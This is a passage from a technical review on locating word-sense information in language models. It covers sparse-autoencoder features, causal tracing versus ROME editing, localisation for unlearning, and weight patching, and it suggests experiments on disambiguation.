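Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18 to 32% of the features active for an ambiguous word in GPT-2, and 19 to 36% in Pythia-410M, were about equally active for both senses. Quadrupling GPT-2's dictionary from 32,000 to 128,000 features made little difference. In both dictionaries, the share was lowest at the ninth of GPT-2's twelve layers, out of five layers tested. GPT-2 Small's D-score for English peaks at the same layer.

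Some features, such as one for nouns, should be active for both senses of a word, but a wrong label can make such a feature misleading. Suppose a feature responds to the word "bank", and the texts where it is most active happen to be about money. A researcher might label it "finance", find it active at the second layer, and conclude that the model has already chosen the financial sense, even though the feature would be just as active in a sentence about a river bank.

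One GPT-2 feature in the paper has an automatic label about adjectives and adverbs that intensify sound or scale. The feature is active on 47.5% of all inputs, and about equally for both senses of 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "kick". The label is clearly wrong, but the paper's explanation that the feature encodes word form is not convincing either, because these words have no form in common. When a feature's top examples share a word, the paper sensibly recommends testing the feature on that word's other senses before trusting the label.

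### Does the right layer to edit show where the information is?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that editing the layer that stores a fact is not necessarily the best way to change that fact.

They used 652 facts that the 28-layer model GPT-J completes correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In one example, adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" cuts the probability that the model names Seattle as the landmark's city from 0.923 to 0.001. Copying the MLP outputs of a few neighbouring layers from the clean run into the noisy one restores some of the probability. The fraction restored is the tracing effect for those layers.

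They then edited each fact with ROME, a method that rewrites the MLP weights of one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They tried nine layers. If tracing showed where to edit, ROME should have worked best on the facts with the largest tracing effect at the edited layer. At the sixth layer, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

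ROME's average score was above 96% of the maximum at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. On average, the edited layer explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most closely related to edit success when the edit forced the model to give the true answer to a noisy prompt, which is almost the same operation as tracing.

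They conclude that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing shows where the information is during a run, whereas editing shows where an intervention can override it. An edit to one layer could therefore override what five or ten other layers contribute, much as adding (0, −6) works anywhere in the toy example. They tested two models of at most 6 billion parameters on short factual prompts in English, and didn't test ambiguous words.

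Inferring a location from a successful edit is no safer. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, picked the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads where probes could best tell true answers from false ones. They then trained the best edit they could find at those heads, and it worked about as well as the same training applied to every head. This doesn't show that the 16 heads encode truthfulness, because training the edit at 16 random heads often worked just as well. So did training it at five of 24 randomly chosen single heads, none of which had high probe accuracy. With a cruder edit, the chosen heads had easily beaten the random ones, so a comparison with random locations can mislead if the edit is weak.

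These results make it hard to conclude much from the only edits here that target word senses. Ait Hou and Hwa used ROME to change a model's prediction for one sense of a word, and measured how far the edit spared the other sense. The selectivity score was 0.519 for ordinary ROME edits, 0.540 for edits restricted to sense-selective neurons, and 0.512 for edits restricted to sense-blind neurons.

The gain of 0.021 is statistically reliable (p = 0.002) but very small. The paper doesn't explain how it calculates the score. If 0.5 means that an edit affects both senses equally, as the values suggest, then even the best edits barely distinguish between them. If the model stored the sense in the sense-selective neurons, editing only the sense-blind ones should have lowered the score by much more than 0.007. The largest gain at any one layer was 0.046, at layer 7, but picking the best of several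 layers after seeing the results tends to overstate the effect. ROME also works at layers where tracing finds little, so a successful edit at one layer would not show that the sense is stored there.

### What researchers have answered since

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that the problem is causal tracing, not localisation in general. Tracing scores components by their effect on the output, so it favours those that turn a stored fact into an answer. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they instead edited the MLP layers where a probe's accuracy at identifying an athlete's sport rises rapidly, which are the layers that add the sport to the athlete's vector.

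Researchers edited models to give the wrong sport for some athletes, then retrained them on the true answers for half of those athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information when tracing was used to choose where to edit, but about 20% when the edits targeted the layers that add the sport. The test was informative only for this task, because the facts in the other tasks were either too easy or too hard to relearn. For word senses, the result suggests paying more attention to the layers where a probe's accuracy climbs than to the layer where it peaks.

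Nobody knows which weights store a fact in an ordinary model, so researchers can only check one method of locating it against another. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the weights in advance. They trained models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on invented people's personal details and restricted the updates from each group of details to its own random 5% of the eligible weights.

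SimNPO, a leading method for making models forget, removed email addresses from the smaller model's answers almost as well as a method given the weights that store them. Yet the weights SimNPO changed barely matched those weights, scoring 0.515 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method given the weights scored 0.915, and fewer of the addresses it removed came back after further training. For phone and driver's licence numbers, the two methods' removals held up equally well after further training. So a method can change what a model outputs without finding where the model stores the information, although the change may not last as well.

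Even a correct location may not show where to edit. In *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026), Qian, Hong and colleagues inserted facts through known sets of weights, and a locating score identified the right set almost perfectly (0.981 on the same scale). Yet the set that stored a fact was the better place to remove it for only 17 of 36 facts, about what chance would predict. LoRA, which trains a small matrix added to the existing weights, was better for 35 of the 36, whichever set held the fact. This resembles the pattern in GPT-J, where some places were good to edit regardless of where tracing located the fact. *Where Identity Lives* (2026), on removing people's identities from models that process images and text, treats causal involvement and editable storage as separate questions.

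### Which weights produce the signal?

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* that activation patching can't distinguish a component that computes information from one that passes it along, because a patched vector includes everything that earlier layers wrote.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, swap weights instead. They take a base model and a version of it that someone has trained to follow instructions, and give both the same prompt. They then copy the weights of one attention head or MLP neuron from the trained model into the base model. To measure the effect, they use a direction in the model's vectors that represents an instruction, such as writing in capital letters:

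share restored = (similarity after the swap − similarity in the base model) / (similarity in the trained model − similarity in the base model)

Similarity here is the cosine between the model's vector at one chosen layer and that direction. If it is 0.2 in the base model, 0.7 in the trained model and 0.3 after the swap, the swap has restored 0.1 of the 0.5 difference, or 20%.

On the capital-letters task in Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching mostly picked out heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mostly picked out neurons in the early layers. Ablating a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little. The early neurons mattered in both tests. Sun and colleagues infer that the early neurons produce the signal, which the heads collect and pass on. As a check, they traced back from the top 20 heads to the neurons that feed them. Averaged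 over six tasks, this recovered 35% of the neurons that weight patching had found, and 54% for the best-matching head.

Suppose a model's early neurons mark "marinated" in "marinated lamb" as a word about food, and a head in the sixth layer copies that mark to "lamb". Copying the head's output from this run into a run on "friendly lamb" would transfer the meat sense, so activation patching would point to the sixth layer. But the head only copies information already present at the adjective, and the weights that associate "marinated" with food are several layers lower, so both layers help build the sense.

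Sun and colleagues tested instruction following, not word senses, and kept only the six tasks for which they could find a reliable direction. Their method also needs a pair of models, one with the ability and one without. For word senses, the obvious pair is two stages of the same model's training. Rivière and Trott did something similar when they reset a Pythia head's matrices to their values after one training step. Copying the heads of Pythia-14M from step 2,000 into the model at step 1,000 would test whether those heads are enough to produce disambiguation. But a poor result would be ambiguous, because the transplanted heads would receive vectors unlike those they had learned to work with.

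Swapping weights can also reveal more than one route to the same answer. Nief and colleagues trained four models on invented film casts, then used the newly trained weights at some tokens and the original weights at others within a single run. The new weights were sometimes enough for the model to name the co-star when used only at the first actor's name or only at the last token before the answer. Using them at both places nearly matched the fully trained model, while using them at every other token instead gave almost zero accuracy.

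The same may be true of word senses. A model could settle the sense of "lamb" partly at that word and partly at a later token that attends to both "marinated" and "lamb". Most studies of left-to-right models measure only the vector at the ambiguous word, so they would miss what happens at the later token.

### When localisation works

Busigin and Pinter's experiments on split words show that a question about where a computation takes place can have a specific answer if it is narrow enough. They asked only which component carries information from a word's first fragment to its last, and they could check the result against the intact word and ordinary two-word sequences.

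The result was more specific than a layer number. Almost all of the effect of the three main heads came from what they copied from the first fragment, and changing where they attended made a negligible difference. When two words shared the first fragment, replacing the successful word's attention output with its partner's lowered its similarity to the intact word only from 0.94 to 0.92, as expected if attention carries information about the first fragment alone.

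The same two steps recur in all twelve models, but at very different depths. The mechanism therefore generalises, but the second-layer location found in Llama 2 does not.

A similar experiment on word senses would need a substitute for the intact word, since no token means only "lamb, the meat". The substitute could be the average late-layer vector of "lamb" in recipes. A researcher would then copy one component's output at a time from "the marinated lamb" into "the friendly lamb" and measure which component moves the final vector of "lamb" furthest towards that average. Adjectives that fit both senses, such as "nice" and "good", would be the control. If swapping those moved the vector just as far, the component would be attaching adjectives to nouns in general, not choosing between senses.
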